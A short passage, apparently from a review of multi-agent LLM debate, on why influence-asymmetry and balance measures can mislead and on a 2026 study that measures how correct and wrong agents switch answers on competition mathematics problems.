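A debate can also score badly on these measures when it works well. Suppose one of three agents finds a proof and the other two, who had shared a wrong answer, accept it immediately. Asymmetry is 1 because that agent has all the influence. Balance is close to 0 because the group converges in one step. Pitre and colleagues designed the measures for discussions in which every participant should have an equal say, and they acknowledge that uneven influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer.

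*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) checks whether evidence that only one correct agent holds at the start spreads to a peer. It also compares how often correct agents switch to a wrong answer with how often wrong agents switch to the correct one. On competition mathematics problems, two existing forms of debate were more likely to mislead a correct agent than to correct a wrong one. These measures need an answer key, but an agent that copies at random cannot score well on them just by making the group agree.
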